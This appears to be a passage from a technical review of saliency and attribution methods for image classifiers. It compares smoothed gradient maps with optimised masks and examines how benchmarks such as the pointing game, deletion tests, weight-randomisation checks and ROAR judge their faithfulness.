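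Penalising total variation only partly prevents the search from finding masks that support a wrong label. When Gupta and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, soundness rose from 0.17 to 0.57, but completeness fell from 0.92 to 0.77. For one image of a bird, the classifier gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. Even with the penalty, the search found a mask that raised the average probability of "frog" to about 0.71.

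### What the classifier determines

The method imposes most of the smoothness, while the classifier has much more influence on where the region lies. These effects are easiest to separate in extremal perturbations, where max-convolution limits how quickly any mask can change across the image. Fong and colleagues replaced the trained weights of VGG16 with random values, starting with the last layer and working back to the first. The highlighted regions changed considerably, although the same limit on slope applied to the masks for the trained and randomised versions. A smooth border is therefore no evidence that a mask describes a trained classifier. The change in location is evidence that the mask depends on the weights, though Fong and colleagues showed it only with example images.

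Masks of different sizes also provide some evidence that smoothness alone does not determine where a mask falls. At 5% of the image, Fong and colleagues' masks covered distinctive parts, such as the fretboard of a banjo or the tusk of an elephant, and larger masks added more of the object. The same smoothness constraint applied to every part of these images, so it cannot explain why the 5% mask fell on the tusk rather than another part of the elephant.

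Fong and Vedaldi tested whether the mask's location still mattered after discarding its exact values. They blurred their masks further and cut them off at various thresholds, which left simple regions that were either kept or deleted. They then edited 5,000 ImageNet images with all three fills, although the search had used only blur. With every fill, the class probability fell quickly as the threshold rose. A higher threshold also deletes more of the image, so some of this drop would have happened with any mask. Deleting regions of equal size elsewhere in the image would show how much of the drop was due to location.

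They also compared the masks at the eyes and feet of animals in 3,558 images from 76 classes. In every class, the masks deleted more around the eyes on average, but the difference varied between animals. The average mask value at the feet was 3.82 times that at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times for bison. The penalties don't favour eyes over feet, so this preference probably reflects the classifier. However, the search started from a disc in the centre of the image, and feet are often near the bottom edge, so the starting point may have contributed.

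## Can a gradient map be smoothed to match a mask?

If smoothing alone could make a gradient map as useful as an optimised mask, the mask's advantage would come from smoothing, and the long search over edited images would add little. Methods for smoothing gradient maps therefore help test whether that search is needed. Researchers have smoothed gradients by altering the input image, changing how signals travel back through the network, blurring the finished map and retraining the network.

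### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, by Smilkov and colleagues, averages the gradient maps of n noisy copies of the image:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇S(x + εₖ), for k = 1, …, n.

Here S is the class score and each εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They recommended a σ of 10–20% of the range of the pixel values, which makes the noise clearly visible, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. They had no ground truth, so they judged the maps by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps looked consistently more coherent than raw gradients and Integrated Gradients. The improvement was largest when the object stood on a uniform background, but they could not explain why.

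Averaging gradients gives the same result as averaging the score first and then taking its gradient. With enough samples, SmoothGrad is therefore the exact gradient of a different function, the mean score over noisy copies of the image. This function has no kinks and has weaker ripples than the original score. For example, the derivative of the layer from the discussion of vision transformers swings between −9 and 11, but averaging it over noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 brings it to about 1.

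SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image, whereas a blur averages neighbouring pixels in a single map. In a linear classifier with checkerboard weights, every noisy copy has the same gradient, so SmoothGrad returns the checkerboard unchanged, while a blur would turn it into an even grey. If the score instead depends only on the image's average brightness, and zigzags as that brightness changes, the gradient map is already uniform. A blur then does nothing, but SmoothGrad averages out the gradient's jumps between positive and negative.

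In a real network, some of the grain changes from one noisy copy of the image to the next. Averaging reduces this part, which includes the grain from max-pooling switching between nearly tied units. The alternating pattern from striding can remain the same across copies, in which case averaging doesn't remove it.

In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues questioned whether SmoothGrad works only by smoothing out local jumps. They found that the recommended noise is large enough to push images across the decision boundary, which lowers the network's accuracy significantly. They suspected that SmoothGrad also collects strong gradients from around that boundary. Their method, NoiseGrad, adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image. It multiplies each weight by a random factor close to 1, with enough variation to reduce accuracy by about 5%.

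They tested the methods on 256 images of handwritten digits placed on unrelated photographs, so the background contained no clue to the class:

| Method | Top-ranked pixels on the digit (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Max sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.73 | 0.341 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.347 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.364 | 0.022 |
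| Both combined | 0.84 | 0.370 | 0.015 |

Faithfulness correlation measures how closely the attributions of removed pixels match the resulting fall in the score. SmoothGrad placed clearly more attribution on the digit, but its faithfulness correlation rose by only about 0.005, against a standard deviation of about 0.16. In this experiment, a map could look much better without predicting the effect of removing pixels noticeably better. NoiseGrad did slightly better, but it explains an average of many altered networks, which may differ from the network in use.

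### The noise level decides what the map shows

In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah and colleagues describe SmoothGrad as a band-pass filter. It weakens both slow and fast variation in the score as one pixel's brightness changes, and keeps what lies between. They use "perturbation" for methods that average gradients over altered inputs, so their theorems about perturbation do not cover the optimisation of a mask.

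The filter has two parts. Taking the gradient multiplies a wave of frequency ω by 2πω, which strengthens fast waves. Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies it by exp(−2π²σ²ω²), which suppresses them. The table shows the steepest slope that remains for waves of height 1, where the frequency is the number of cycles between black (0) and white (1):

| Noise level σ | 1 cycle | 5 cycles | 20 cycles |
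|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw gradient) | 6.3 | 31.4 | 125.7 |
| 0.02 | 6.2 | 25.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The fastest wave dominates the raw gradient, the middle one dominates at σ = 0.02, and only the slowest one matters at σ = 0.1. Maps of the same image at different values of σ can therefore rank the pixels differently. Suppose the score follows a one-cycle wave of height 2 in pixel A and a five-cycle wave of height 1 in pixel B. At σ = 0.02, the slopes are 12.5 for A and 25.8 for B, so B looks more important. At σ = 0.1, the slopes are 10.3 for A and 0.2 for B, so A looks far more important.

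Mehrpanah and colleagues show such changes in maps of ResNet-50 made with SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each gradient before averaging. They propose two remedies. The first selects the noise level whose filter best matches the classifier's spectrum. The second, SpectralLens, averages maps over noise levels from 0 to 1. They add that the "optimal" level is the one that extracts the most information, whether or not people find that information relevant.

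Their formula for squared gradients predicts that noise suppresses fast waves here too, but this cannot be true in general. For example, the derivative of 0.01 sin(1000x) varies between −10 and 10. Over noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the derivative averages almost zero, but its square averages 50, because squares are never negative and so cannot cancel. The filter theory therefore fits ordinary SmoothGrad better than the squared version, which both remedies use. The differences between the published maps do not depend on this formula.

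### Averaging along a path

Integrated Gradients addresses saturation by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, but its maps remain noisy. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues traced part of the noise to the path. For one photograph, the score hardly changed over the last 70% of the path, although the gradient stayed large. The pixels' contributions over that stretch must nearly cancel out, but an individual pixel can still build up a large positive or negative attribution.

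Their method, Guided IG, uses the network's derivatives to choose the path. Integrated Gradients brightens all pixels together, whereas Guided IG changes only the pixels with the smallest absolute derivatives at each step. By default, these are the lowest 10% of the pixels that have not yet reached their final value.

A two-pixel example shows why this can help. Let the score be f = x₁ + 3x₁(1 − x₁)x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an image of (1, 1). Pixel 2 affects the score only when pixel 1 is grey (between 0 and 1). Integrated Gradients passes through these grey values and gives each pixel an attribution of 0.5. At the baseline, the derivative is 1 for pixel 1 and 0 for pixel 2, so Guided IG moves pixel 2 first, which doesn't change the score. Pixel 1 then receives the full attribution of 1. This agrees with deletion, because setting pixel 2 to 0 in the image leaves the score at 1.

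Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the maps with regions that people had marked in 3,965 ImageNet photographs and 165 photographs of the retina. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a random pixel inside the region has a higher value than a random pixel outside it, so 0.5 is chance:

| Method | ImageNet, Inception network | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.643 |
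| Raw gradient | 0.634 | 0.801 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG with 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.773 | 0.637 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.761 | 0.837 |

On ImageNet, adding SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients helped about twice as much as adapting the integration path. But on retinal photographs, it lowered the AUC from 0.833 to 0.637, slightly below the score of an edge detector that does not use the network. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggested that sparser maps may suit these images better.

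The benefit of smoothing in this test depends partly on the size of the regions people marked. An ImageNet object usually fills a large connected area, so a method that spreads attribution over surrounding pixels will cover more of the marked region. The signs of retinal disease, by contrast, can be tiny.

### Blocking weak signals inside the network

In RectGrad, the method of Kim and colleagues, a ReLU passes a derivative back only if the unit's activation multiplied by that derivative exceeds a threshold τ. For example, with τ = 0.1:

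| Unit | Activation | Incoming derivative | Product | Ordinary gradient | RectGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0 |

The threshold τ is a percentile of the products in each layer. With τ = 0, the rule reduces to Guided Backpropagation multiplied by the image. In their examples, the maps hardly changed between the 20th and 80th percentiles, probably because most activations are zero and τ stays close to zero. Higher percentiles made the maps sparser. In photographs of a cabbage butterfly, percentiles between 80 and 90 highlighted the butterfly and nearby flowers or grass, while those above 95 highlighted mainly the spots on its wings.

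RectGrad resembles a mask's sparsity penalty more than its smoothness constraints, since both remove weak responses without making neighbouring pixels similar. To check that sparsity alone did not explain the difference, Kim and colleagues also applied a final threshold to the competing maps, and RectGrad's background still looked cleaner. But a RectGrad map is no longer the derivative of the class score. The choice of threshold also determines whether the map shows the whole butterfly or only its spots, and RectGrad does not test whether either region is enough for the classifier.

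### Working in a coarse layer

Grad-CAM builds its map from the activation maps of a late convolutional layer rather than from the image's pixels. In ResNet50, these activation maps have only 7 by 7 positions for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Grad-CAM gives each one a single weight, the gradient of the class score with respect to that map, averaged over all positions. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result. Suppose one map has the activations 0, 4, 1 and 0 with a weight of 0.5, and another has 3, 0, 0 and 1 with a weight of −0.2. The weighted sum is −0.6, 2, 0.5 and −0.2, which becomes 0, 2, 0.5 and 0 after negative values are set to zero.

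A Grad-CAM map, like a coarse mask, is smooth because it has few cells. It also leaves out the pooling and striding in earlier layers, so the noise they add to gradients doesn't affect it. Rao, Böhle and Schiele argue in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that comparing Grad-CAM with pixel-level gradients is unfair, because Grad-CAM explains only the last part of the network.

One study compared methods on grids of four photographs, each from a different class and each classified by the network with at least 99% confidence. A map for one class should put its positive attribution in the cell that contains that class. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in that cell, so an even map would score 0.25. At the image's pixels, gradient methods were almost as likely to put positive attribution outside the correct cell as inside it. Most of Grad-CAM's advantage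 disappeared when all the methods were applied to the coarse final convolutional layer, where Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the layer's activations did about as well as Grad-CAM.

Averaging the gradients over positions also causes another error. In another test, Rao and colleagues passed the four photographs through the network separately, so that only one of them could affect the score being explained. When a second photograph showed the same class, Grad-CAM highlighted both. The map was smooth and marked the right kind of object, but one of the two highlighted regions had no influence on the score.

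### Filtering the gradient

FORGrad, by Muzellec and colleagues, removes the gradient's high spatial frequencies with a low-pass filter. For each combination of network and attribution method, they tried cut-offs from 224, which leaves the gradient unfiltered, down to 0. They chose the one with the best average faithfulness (insertion score minus deletion score) on 1,280 ImageNet images. For the gradient multiplied by the image, the best cut-off was 10 cycles per image, which is lower than the 14 cycles that a row of Fong and Vedaldi's 28-by-28 mask can represent.

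On 1,280 other images, the filter had these effects for ResNet50:

| Method | Faithfulness before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Gradient × image | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |

SmoothGrad gained the most from the filter, although it already averages gradients over noisy inputs. This supports the distinction between averaging over inputs and smoothing across the image. After filtering, SmoothGrad scored higher than Sobol (0.34), one of the best methods in the comparison that only query the network's output. SquareGrad, which averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the input, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over those copies, gained nothing from the filter.

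Testing on new images protects against a cut-off that suits only the tuning images, but not against a bias in the measure, because tuning and testing used the same measure. The unfiltered gradient was among the candidates, so tuning could not lower the score except by chance. The size of the gains is therefore more informative than the fact that most methods improved.

A second measure, μFidelity, showed no such gain. It replaces random sets of pixels with a baseline value and correlates the fall in the classifier's score with those pixels' attributions. μFidelity fell from 0.40 to 0.39 for the raw gradient and from 0.45 to 0.44 for SmoothGrad. Muzellec and colleagues argued that μFidelity favours high frequencies, because even random maps score better when they are grainier. The insertion test may also be biased, in favour of smooth maps, because they reveal larger connected pieces of the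 image.

### Blurring the finished map

Rao and colleagues applied a simpler remedy, a Gaussian blur of the finished map, to Integrated Gradients and to the gradient multiplied by the image. In their grid test with VGG11, wider blurs gave better results for both. With the widest kernel, 257 pixels across, blurred Integrated Gradients at the pixel level beat Grad-CAM at the final layer. These two methods also tended more to succeed on the same images, as the rank correlation between their scores rose from 0.34 to 0.80.

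The blur works because positive and negative contributions cancel. Suppose the correct cell contains contributions of 3, −1, 4 and −2, and another cell contains 3, −4, 2 and −3. The score is the correct cell's share of the positive values, which is 7 out of 12, or 0.58. A wide blur that replaces each value with its cell's average makes the correct cell positive and the other negative, so the score rises to 1. In one of their examples, a grid with a dog and a wolf, the unblurred map for the dog highlighted both animals, while the blurred map highlighted only the dog.

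That kernel had a standard deviation of about 64 pixels, and each photograph in the grid was 224 pixels wide. The grid test measures only how well a map locates the photograph containing the evidence, so it does not penalise a blur this wide for obscuring where on the dog the evidence lies. The blur did lower the scores slightly in the test with disconnected photographs, because it spread attribution across their borders.

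Blurring also failed in some networks. In ResNet18, it improved Integrated Gradients but not the gradient multiplied by the image. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which centres the values inside the network on zero. The sign of a contribution then no longer reliably shows whether it supports the class, so blurring cannot separate the evidence for the class from the evidence against it. When they tested this by adding batch normalisation to VGG11, the improvement from blurring disappeared.

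What one blurs also matters. In the earlier example of a striped texture, both classifiers have gradients of 2 and −2, but only classifier A depends on the stripes. Averaging over the four pixels gives these values:

| Averaged quantity | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradients | 2 | 2 |
| Signed gradients | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × (image − fill) | 0.8 | 0 |

Only the last row differs between the two classifiers. FORGrad filters the gradient before multiplying it by the image, so it can lose this difference. Rao and colleagues multiplied first and then blurred, which is closer to what a coarse mask does. If a mask search starts from the intact image and replaces masked pixels with zero, the derivative for each mask cell is exactly a local sum of gradient times image. The blurred map is therefore nearly the first step of a mask search. This is the strongest evidence that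 smoothing explains much of a mask's clean appearance.

### Measuring the distance from the original gradient

A smoothed gradient map describes a smoother function than the one the network computes. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah and colleagues call this smoother function a surrogate. They define the "explanation gap" as the squared distance between the network's gradients and the surrogate's, summed over the data. The raw gradient uses no surrogate, so its gap is zero.

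Most methods never construct their surrogate explicitly, so this distance is hard to calculate. Mehrpanah and colleagues instead estimated it by how much a method changes expected frequency, their measure of grain. They averaged the results over 1,000 images and reported these values, multiplied by 10,000:

| Method | Plain ReLU network, Imagenette | ResNet50, ImageNet | Vision transformer, ImageNet |
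|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.253 | 0.221 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.221 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.133 | 0.181 |

The estimated gap is each row's difference from the top row. The paper prints Grad-CAM's value for ResNet50 as 1.133, but the gap it reports, 0.130, implies a value of 0.133.

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy inputs, reduced the grain by 27% in the plain network, but by only 6% in ResNet50 and less than 1% in the vision transformer. Its maps for the two larger networks were therefore still far from a mask-like blob. Grad-CAM halved the grain in ResNet50 and had the largest gap in both larger networks.

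A small gap does not show that a map agrees with the raw gradient, although a large one shows that they differ. Turning a gradient map upside down would leave its expected frequency unchanged and its estimated gap at zero, even though it would highlight the wrong pixels. The measure also treats closeness to the raw gradient as faithfulness. That may be reasonable for studying how the classifier responds to tiny changes, but the raw gradient is the wrong standard for finding which region the classifier relies on. A mask could have a large gap and still correctly predict the effect of deletion.

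### Training a network with cleaner gradients

Another option is to change the network so that its exact gradient is smoother. Mehrpanah and colleagues did this in their experiment with rounded ReLUs, using the SoftPlus function, (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)). When the input moves from −0.001 to 0.001, the ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of SoftPlus with β = 0.9 stays within 0.001 of 0.5.

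In the plain Imagenette network, SoftPlus with β = 0.9 lowered the expected frequency of the raw gradient from 0.390 to 0.202. This is well below what SmoothGrad achieved with the ReLU network, and the explanation gap is still zero because there is no surrogate. Adding SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency only slightly further, to 0.196.

Smoother activations made the networks less accurate when training continued for about 200 epochs. For their main comparisons, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a fixed validation accuracy, such as 60% for Imagenette and 70% for CIFAR-10. Without this stopping rule, standard networks still tended to have grainier gradients, but the trend was less clear. The trend also did not hold for a vision transformer trained with each type of activation. Its raw gradient had an expected frequency of 0.239 with ReLU and 0.248 with the smoother GELU, the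 reverse of what their theory predicts.

Two groups have reported different effects from adding noise to the training images. Smilkov and colleagues found that it made maps cleaner for both a small digit classifier and Inception, and that combining it with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps, but they presented only example images, without measurements. Mehrpanah and colleagues reported a negligible effect on the gradient's high frequencies and omitted the results. The groups used different networks and judged the maps in different ways, so it is unclear whether their findings conflict.

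Adversarial training is more directly connected to grain. It trains the network on images with small changes chosen to raise its error. If every pixel can change by up to ε, the worst change moves the score by about ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. In the earlier checkerboard of 10,000 pixels, that sum is large even though the positive and negative derivatives nearly cancel. Adversarial training therefore penalises the alternating pattern that ordinary changes in lighting don't reveal. Kim and colleagues cite three studies that found much cleaner gradient maps in adversarially trained networks.

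Retraining helps someone who is building a new classifier and wants readable gradients. It cannot explain a classifier already in use, because the cleaner map comes from a network with different weights and possibly different accuracy.

### What smoothing cannot replace

A smoothed gradient map can look like a mask and highlight similar regions, but computing it does not involve deleting a region and observing the result. To see why this matters, compare the earlier score for two white pixels, the smaller of 1 and x₁ + x₂, with their average brightness. The baseline is black:

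| | Smaller of 1 and x₁ + x₂ | (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the image | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, each pixel | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score after deleting one pixel | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score after deleting both pixels | 0 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients gives identical maps for the two classifiers, and the maps stay identical however much one blurs them, even though deleting a single pixel is enough to tell the classifiers apart. With 10% noise, SmoothGrad instead leaves the first classifier's map blank, because the noise almost never moves that classifier's score off its flat part.

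Researchers can threshold a smoothed map, delete the highlighted region and run the classifier. The deletion test repeats this at a series of thresholds, but the results don't change the map. A mask search uses the result of each partial deletion to choose which region to try next, so it can reveal that two regions substitute for each other.

It is harder to judge how much this feedback adds in real classifiers, because the comparisons by Muzellec and colleagues, Rao and colleagues, and Kapishnikov and colleagues described above did not include optimised masks. A direct test would multiply the gradient by the difference between the image and the fill, blur the result, select a region with the same area as the mask, and delete that region and the mask's region with the same fill.

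## Are less noisy maps more faithful to the classifier?

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for a real classifier, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. For example, a faithful map should change when the classifier changes, and deleting the pixels the map ranks highest should lower the class score.

These tests often give conflicting results. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have found different attribution methods to be most faithful. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings).

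The comparisons below that include both optimised masks and gradient maps date from 2017 to 2021 and used convolutional networks. They do not show how the two families compare on current classifiers.

### Drawing a box around the object

A localisation test checks whether the map alone is enough to draw a correct box around the main object. Fong and Vedaldi ran this test on about 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted a box as correct if the area it shared with the reference box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered. A box of the right size therefore fails if it is shifted sideways by more than a third of its width.

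They tried three rules for deciding which pixels of a map counted as highlighted. The value rule keeps pixels above a fixed level. The energy rule keeps the brightest pixels that together hold a fixed share of the map's total. The mean rule keeps pixels above a fixed multiple of the map's average. They tuned the cut-off for each method on separate images, and these were the percentages of wrong boxes:

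| Method | Value rule | Energy rule | Mean rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised mask | 44.0 | 43.1 | 43.2 |
| Raw gradient | 46.0 | 43.9 | 41.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 |
| Occlusion | 51.2 | 49.4 | 48.6 |
| Excitation Backprop | 46.1 | 38.7 | 39.0 |

Occlusion covers fixed patches of the image and records how much the score falls for each one. Excitation Backprop sends a signal for the class back through the network and multiplies it by the activations of each layer.

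The mask had a lower error than the gradient under two rules and a higher error under the third. These gaps were at most 2 points, whereas changing the rule moved the gradient's error by more than 4 points. With the mean rule, the best cut-off for the gradient was five times the map's average, which removes weak speckles in the background. So a simple threshold was enough to make the grainy gradient map competitive. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth, but they had a higher error than the raw gradient under every rule.

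### The pointing game

In the pointing game, a map succeeds if its highest point lies on the target object. On everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, Fong and Vedaldi's masks succeeded 37.5% of the time, barely more than the gradient's 36.4%. Grad-CAM reached 41.1% and plain occlusion 44.5%. The masks' lead over the gradient was slightly larger, 30.6% to 28.2%, on difficult images, where the target class fills less than a quarter of the frame and at least one other class is present.

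Surprisingly, occlusion beat an optimised mask. When Fong and Vedaldi occluded with soft-edged, blurred circles, the result rose to 45.4%. They concluded that blurring small regions was sound but that their search for a mask worked poorly on this task. They had noticed that the search produced poor masks for very small objects.

Two years later, Fong and colleagues played the game with extremal perturbations, on COCO and on VOC07, an older set of 4,952 test photographs:

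| Method | VOC07, VGG16 | VOC07, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Raw gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

RISE covers the image with many random patterns and weights each pattern by its effect on the score. Extremal perturbations beat the gradient by 12 to 22 points in every column, but beat Grad-CAM in only one. Grad-CAM does not search over masks, so a method can do well in the pointing game without such a search.

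Smoothing may explain part of the gap between extremal perturbations and the gradient. An extremal mask is nearly binary and has no single highest point, so Fong and colleagues added up the masks for four areas and blurred the sum. The blur's standard deviation was 9% of the image's shorter side, or about 20 pixels for a side of 224. They do not say whether they also blurred the gradient maps.

Blurring a map can change where its highest point falls. Suppose a row of a map has the values 0, 9, 0, 0, 5, 6, 5, 0, and the object covers the fifth to seventh positions. The highest value is the stray 9, which counts as a miss. Averaging each value with its two neighbours turns the 9 into 3 and the 6 into about 5.3, so the highest point now lies on the object. Rao and colleagues found with their grids of photographs that blurring can strongly affect localisation in practice. The 2019 comparison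 would isolate the effect of the mask search only if every map had the same blur.

Fong and colleagues also chose the mask areas to suit each dataset. The largest mask covered 20% of the image for VOC07 and 10% for COCO, whose objects are smaller.

### Why finding the object is a different task

A classifier may recognise boats by the water around them. A faithful map for "boat" would then highlight the water, and the pointing game would count it as a miss. A program that outlines objects without using the classifier would score a hit every time. Localisation therefore tests faithfulness only if we assume that the classifier relies on the object, which is one of the things an attribution map is meant to show.

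Even when the classifier uses the object, it may need only part of it. If a dog's face fills 10% of the dog's box and is enough for the classifier, a box drawn exactly around the face has an overlap of 0.1 and fails. Fong and Vedaldi therefore did not expect their masks to be especially competitive at localisation, since the deletion game searches for the smallest decisive region or for a misleading association, such as the spoon in the photograph of chocolate sauce. For the localisation and pointing tests, they searched for masks that lowered the probabilities of the network's top five classes instead of using the default settings.

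### Deletion and insertion

The deletion and insertion tests remove or restore pixels in order of attributed importance and track the class score. With a good map, the score falls quickly under deletion and rises quickly under insertion. Researchers usually summarise each test by the average score over all steps. For example, if the scores after deleting 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the pixels are 1, 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.3. A map with scores of 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 averages 0.5, which is worse because the score falls more slowly.

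Unlike localisation, these tests measure the classifier's own response, and smoother maps have not consistently scored better on them. In the comparison by Myana and colleagues described earlier, SmoothGrad had much less grain than Integrated Gradients but less than half its insertion score. But filtering improved the scores of most gradient maps on the combined insertion and deletion measure used by Muzellec and colleagues.

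Fong and Vedaldi used a variant of the deletion test to find the smallest effective box. They kept the part of each map above a threshold, drew the tightest box around it, blurred the image inside the box and ran GoogLeNet again. They repeated this for a range of thresholds and expressed the fall in probability as a share of the fall from blurring the whole image. For each method, they took the smallest box that achieved at least a given share. On average, their masks gave the smallest boxes for all four shares tested (80, 90, 95 and 99%).

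Drawing a tight box puts scattered maps at a disadvantage. Suppose a map highlights a region of 40 by 40 pixels that is enough to suppress the class, plus one stray pixel 100 pixels further right and 100 further down. The box must now cover 140 by 140 pixels, about 12 times the area, so a single stray pixel can spoil the result of an otherwise correct map. Blurring the gradient maps before drawing the boxes would show how much of the masks' advantage came from the absence of stray pixels.

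### Are masks tested on their own objective?

The more serious objection to these results is that the test is circular. The optimisation that produces a deletion mask searches for a small region that lowers GoogLeNet's class probability when blurred. The smallest-box test then measures how small a region can be and still have this effect. A gradient map does not come from such a search, so the mask should score better even if it is no better as an explanation.

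A user who wants to know which small region the classifier needs can reasonably choose the method that searches for that region. But the method's better result on the test then shows only that the search worked. The test cannot be used to distinguish a mask that removed evidence for the class from one that exploited a quirk of the network, because both lower the score.

In the ablations by Qi and colleagues described earlier, removing the smoothness penalty from the fine masks slightly improved the deletion score but made the insertion score much worse. Judged by deletion alone, the masks without the penalty would have ranked higher, even though they seem to rely more on quirks of the network.

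Testing a mask under conditions that the search did not use partly avoids this circularity. In Fong and Vedaldi's experiment, described earlier, masks found with blur still lowered the probability quickly when the blur was replaced with a constant or noise fill. This is good evidence that the masks do not depend on the exact details of the blur. But all three fills create unnatural images, so each could lower the probability for reasons unrelated to the missing evidence.

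Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large that effect can be. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet test images correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour. A new network trained on images edited in the same way classified 63.53% correctly. Most of the information needed to recognise the object was still in the edited images, but the original network could not use it.

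The score in a deletion test can therefore fall sharply even when the removed pixels contain little unique information. The test is still useful for comparing maps, because every map faces the same problem, but maps whose deletions produce stranger images can get an undeserved advantage.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that do not edit the image. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, one layer at a time from last to first, and computed a new map after each step. A map that barely changes cannot be describing what the network learned. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a second network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network has learned nothing useful about the classes, so its maps should differ from those of one trained on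 the correct labels.

The raw gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation failed. Its maps of a bird hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random, so they depended mostly on the image. In this case, the raw gradient's maps depended more on the trained classifier, although they were grainier than Guided Backpropagation's.

Adebayo and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the image by randomising the classifier's layers. After they had randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of the bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute value remained similar. But the ranking by signed value lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Both methods multiply gradients by pixel values, which copies the image's structure into the map whatever the gradient is. Someone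 who looks only at the brightness of such a map could miss that its signs have become meaningless.

When Fong and colleagues ran the weight test on the hybrid version of extremal perturbations, the highlighted regions changed considerably. The maps therefore depend on the weights, but Fong and colleagues reported no similarity measure that would allow a comparison with gradient maps.

A map can also pass the test without being faithful. If someone shuffled the pixels of every gradient map in the same fixed way, the shuffled maps would still change with the weights and pass, but they would not show where the evidence is.

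Failing the weight test can also be ambiguous, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the data. Its experiments used images with more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, and compared a network trained to name the shape, one trained to name the digit and one with random weights. Both the raw gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed this version. A likely reason is that maps of a photograph with a single prominent object tend to look alike, since almost any method that responds to edges will outline that object.

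### Adversarial images

We can test whether a map is faithful without changing the network by using adversarial images, which look the same to a person as the originals but change the network's answer. A faithful map should also change, while one that mostly traces visible edges may not.

Fong and Vedaldi computed maps for clean and adversarial images and trained a second network to identify, from a map alone, which kind of image it came from. This network was right 93.6% of the time with optimised masks, far more often than with any other type of map they tested. The masks therefore contained information about the classifier's changed behaviour, but they did not necessarily mark the pixels responsible for it, since the second network could have used any consistent difference between the two groups of masks.

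In a further experiment on 5,000 adversarial images, applying the mask restored the original predicted label in 40.64% of cases. This suggests that the masks located the harmful changes, but adversarial patterns vary rapidly from pixel to pixel, so blurring any part of the image weakens them there. Testing whether the location mattered would require blurring randomly placed regions of the same size.

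### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues addressed the problem of unnatural images by retraining the classifier, a procedure they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the edited images. If the map had found the important pixels, the new network should do badly. They trained five networks for each setting and compared the maps with a random ranking and an edge detector.

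These are the accuracies after removing 90% of the pixels in two of their datasets, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). Lower numbers mean a better map:

| Ranking of the pixels | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Raw gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 |
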